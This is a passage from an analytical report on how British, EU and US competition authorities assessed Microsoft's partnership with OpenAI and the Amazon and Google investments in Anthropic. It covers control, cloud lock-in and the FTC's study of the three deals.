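| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | OpenAI's payments continue until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
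| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped share of profits | Stake of about 27% | Remains a major shareholder |

The changes to computing and sales support the CMA's view that OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft. Six days after the October agreement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. But in February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the exclusive licence still stood, and that certain API calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure. They ended both restrictions two months later.

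The 27% stake strengthens the case for control, though probably not enough to change the result. In Britain a stake of that size usually indicates material influence, which Microsoft already had, so the CMA would again have to prove de facto control. In the EU the stake is slightly below the 30% in Sollac/BAMESA, and the supply contracts that might have compensated for the smaller stake are now looser than when Vestager closed the merger question.

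The way Microsoft got the stake is better evidence of its power. According to GeekWire, its 2019 investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent for its 2025 restructuring. Microsoft could also hold up a SoftBank-led financing, which depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

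The CMA seems to have known about this. It described one of Microsoft's rights, which it did not name, as a type of financial investor protection. It also noted OpenAI's argument that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the restructuring to gain influence. Merger authorities generally treat a veto over a company's structure as normal protection for a minority investor, because it does not give the investor control over what the company makes or sells. That is reasonable for most companies, but the veto was very valuable in this case because OpenAI had to restructure to raise the money it needed.

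### What the court documents add

Outsiders can use the documents from Musk's lawsuit to check some of what the CMA blacked out, although Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case. The documents contain further examples of strong influence. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a revenue target of $100 million in 2022 to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

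An investor that makes its next payment depend on a sales target is affecting commercial policy. But OpenAI could in principle have refused and looked for money elsewhere, and the exchange about ChatGPT concerned a launch Altman already wanted to make quickly. These documents fit the CMA's finding of a high level of material influence. They don't show Microsoft setting OpenAI's policy against its managers' wishes, which would be much stronger evidence of de facto control.

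The evidence is more damaging to Microsoft on a question the CMA never reached, whether Microsoft would have built its own models if it had not had OpenAI's. Nadella said in a deposition that Bill Gates wanted the company to "just do our own". At the trial in May 2026, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported him saying that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". A reverse killer acquisition case needs this kind of evidence. Microsoft can answer that its own models might have arrived too late to matter. In a 2019 email, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that he was "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google in training models.

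The jury in Musk's case found that he had brought his claims too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge then dismissed the claims. The verdict therefore leaves open how far Microsoft's influence went.

Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. In April 2022, while preparing to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had given Microsoft its opportunity in personal computers and then lost the lead to it. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of its total. Cutting OpenAI off would therefore be costly for Microsoft, so its contracts give it less control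 than they appear to on paper.

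## Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, and the American study of all three deals

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has raised billions of dollars from both Amazon and Google. Both companies sell it computing power and develop AI models that compete with Claude. The claim of hidden control is weaker for these deals than for Microsoft's with OpenAI, mainly because neither investor is Anthropic's only major backer. But a deal can weaken competition without giving anyone control, and the FTC's year-long study of all three partnerships found some evidence that these partnerships might do so.

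### The terms of the Anthropic deals

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It used convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic agreed to build future models on Trainium and Inferentia, chips that Amazon designs, and to work with Amazon on later versions. Anthropic also licensed its models for use in Amazon's products and promised to keep offering them on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using AI models from several companies. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion.

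Google had publicly committed $2.55 billion to Anthropic by January 2025, partly in non-voting shares and partly in convertible notes. It supplies Anthropic with computing and sells access to Claude through Vertex AI, its equivalent of Bedrock. Google and Amazon may both consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Google's right to do so is in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of that letter only in April 2024, while it was asking about Amazon, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

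The table compares the three deals as they stood in January 2025.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Votes | Only on protecting its investment | None | None |
| Board access | Non-voting observer until July 2024 | No seat disclosed; may consult managers | No seat; may consult managers |
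| Cloud exclusivity | Exclusive until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | None, but Amazon is the main provider | None |
| Technology licence | Exclusive, except for AGI | Non-exclusive, for Amazon's services | Non-exclusive right to distribute models |

In October 2025 Anthropic expanded its contract with Google, announcing that it would use up to one million of Google's chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The next month it added Microsoft as a supplier, agreeing to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

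In 2023 OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to if Microsoft withheld computing power. Anthropic could have moved work between Amazon and Google, with some difficulty, so neither could threaten it in the same way. Each investor also has reason to object if Anthropic starts to favour the other. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects some of its directors, which further limits shareholders' influence.

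### Why the CMA could review neither deal

On 27 September 2024 the CMA decided that it could not review Amazon's deal. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold, then £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%. Amazon said it had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA did not decide whether that was true, but wrote that supply contracts and consultation rights like Amazon's could in principle contribute to such influence. Headlines such as the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* were therefore misleading.

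The same deal might qualify for review under the market-share condition added in January 2025. If Amazon has a third of some UK cloud market, a new investment in Anthropic could meet that condition, and the CMA would then have to decide how much influence Amazon has over Anthropic.

The CMA did answer that question for Google, finding on 19 November 2024 that it had no material influence over Anthropic, and so no level of control that British law recognises. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. The two companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

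This reasoning would help Amazon less, because Amazon had invested more, was the main supplier, and offers its own chips only through its own cloud. The CMA also said that a non-exclusive contract does not rule out material influence, and that two suppliers could both have it. Still, Amazon's position at Anthropic was clearly weaker than Microsoft's at OpenAI.

### Inflection, where Microsoft took the team

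The CMA opened five inquiries into AI partnerships, as the law firm Weil notes, and treated only Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the core of Inflection's team, and Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, and gave considerable weight to the team's know-how and Microsoft's access to Inflection's intellectual property. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had a limited presence in the UK.

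That decision partly answers Caffarra's complaint that companies can avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's staff. The CMA didn't need to measure influence over a separate company, because the people and know-how had moved to Microsoft. Deals in which an investor leaves a start-up intact and supplies its money and computing are harder for an authority to review. In the fifth case, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, the CMA found the agreements were too small to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

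### What the FTC asked and found

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It asked for their contracts, their reasons for the deals, their internal analyses of competition, and evidence of the investors' influence over decisions such as product launches, prices and hiring. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

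The investors had more rights than their votes suggest. They had significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights, and at least one received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. One contract effectively stopped the AI company from releasing a new model itself before putting it on the investor's cloud. The timing of a release is a commercial decision, so this term seems to give the investor the kind of influence over policy that the CMA looks for. The staff blacked out the names, so outsiders cannot tell whose contract it was. The staff also pointed out that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who was not Microsoft's appointee to OpenAI's board and left it in 2023.

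Much of the invested money comes back to the investor as cloud spending. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary cloud company, invests $4 billion in Linnet, and Linnet must spend all of it on Harrow's computing. If supplying that computing costs Harrow $2.5 billion, Harrow has paid $2.5 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion and can report $4 billion of sales. An investor without a cloud would have to pay the full price. Harrow's advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same capacity to another customer.

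The public figures for Anthropic fit this pattern. It promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. It also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract. But in an internal list of reasons for a partnership, a cloud company put the large cloud commitment first. Another document described the risk of building data centres for the partner as small, because the cloud company could resell the capacity or use it itself.

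Spending commitments and technology also make it harder to change supplier. Software written for Amazon's chips does not run on Nvidia's, and a company that leaves a cloud may have to pay to move its data. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and seems to have still been moving 17 months later. A developer with two suppliers has more choice than OpenAI had, but may have to adapt its software to two kinds of chip.

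The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and revenue, and at least one planned to use the output of its partner's models to train its own. In some cases, engineers from one company worked inside the other. One cloud company described a partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what computing AI companies would need in future. All three investors develop competing models, so they could use such knowledge against their own partners as well as against other cloud companies. The staff did not establish that anyone had used the information to harm a partner.

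### Why the study reached no legal conclusion

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had questioned only the five companies in the deals, and would have needed evidence from customers and rivals to judge the effect on competition. They limited themselves to "areas to watch" and wrote mostly about effects the partnerships could have. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said more strongly in the agency's press release that partnerships by large technology firms "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

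Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but dissented from the section on areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called the section speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He is right about the section's predictions, but it also contains facts. For example, one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

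Ferguson objected to the section but still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology firms do not control AI companies in order to blunt a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections but thought the study clearly showed how much Google, Amazon and Microsoft shape AI markets. She suggested that the FTC might later look at whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

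### The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft

The FTC is also investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of the market for business computing. Unlike the 6(b) study, this inquiry could lead to a lawsuit. It began under Khan, and Ferguson continued it as chair. In late 2024, the FTC sent Microsoft a long demand for information covering records back to 2016. Most of the questions were about software licensing, including whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds. About a third concerned AI and reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own work after investing in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

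By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The inquiry was still open in June, when Feiner wrote in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that Microsoft, which had long avoided such cases, might now face one. The FTC does not appear to have sued Microsoft or closed the inquiry since. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are separate and concern safety incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

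Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he had sued too late, did not settle whether Microsoft and OpenAI had merged in practice.

### Harm without control

The suspicion about Microsoft's cancelled work is a reverse killer acquisition theory, which doesn't require Microsoft to control OpenAI. Microsoft could drop its own models because it had OpenAI's, even if it couldn't tell OpenAI what to do. The FTC's staff found some support for this. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. The staff blacked out the company's name, but it sounds like Microsoft, whose chief executive later testified that it could not afford two supercomputers. Another document suggests otherwise, describing partnerships as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. In that case, the public would lose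 a competitor for a few years at most and might gain a better one later.

A stake in a competitor can also weaken a company's incentive to compete. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic and lost a customer to it who was worth $100 in profit to either company. Google's shares would give it a claim on $10 of Anthropic's profit. Google would still prefer to keep the customer, but slightly less strongly than if it had no stake. The effect is small at 10%, and smaller still if most of the customers Google loses go to OpenAI. Non-voting shares address the concern about control but don't change this effect.

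Several of these harms depend on the investor being a supplier. A cloud company might reserve scarce chips for its partner and turn away other developers, or commit a large partner to its own cloud so that rival clouds lose an important customer. Of the three sets of merger rules, only the American rules let an authority consider these harms without first establishing control.

Cross-investment makes some of these harms less likely. Microsoft now invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells computing power to OpenAI. A developer with three large suppliers can bargain, and a cloud company that shut out every developer except the one it favoured would lose a lot of business. But Microsoft's interests are far from balanced, because its stake in OpenAI in October 2025 was worth about 27 times the maximum it agreed to invest in Anthropic.

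Depending on three companies instead of one also does little to limit the flow of information or restore the motive to compete. It may make both problems worse, because the same few companies gain a financial interest in several competing developers and perhaps some knowledge of their plans. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the CMA has expressed concern about an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving a few large technology firms. Having several backers is therefore a good argument against the claim that one of them controls Anthropic, but a much weaker argument against the claim that the deals reduce competition.

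The EU may soon act on cloud computing without having to prove control. *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026) reported on 4 December that both companies could become "gatekeepers", the EU's term for firms that must follow special rules of conduct under its Digital Markets Act. Such rules could make it easier for an AI developer to leave a cloud provider, but the provider would keep its shares in the developer.
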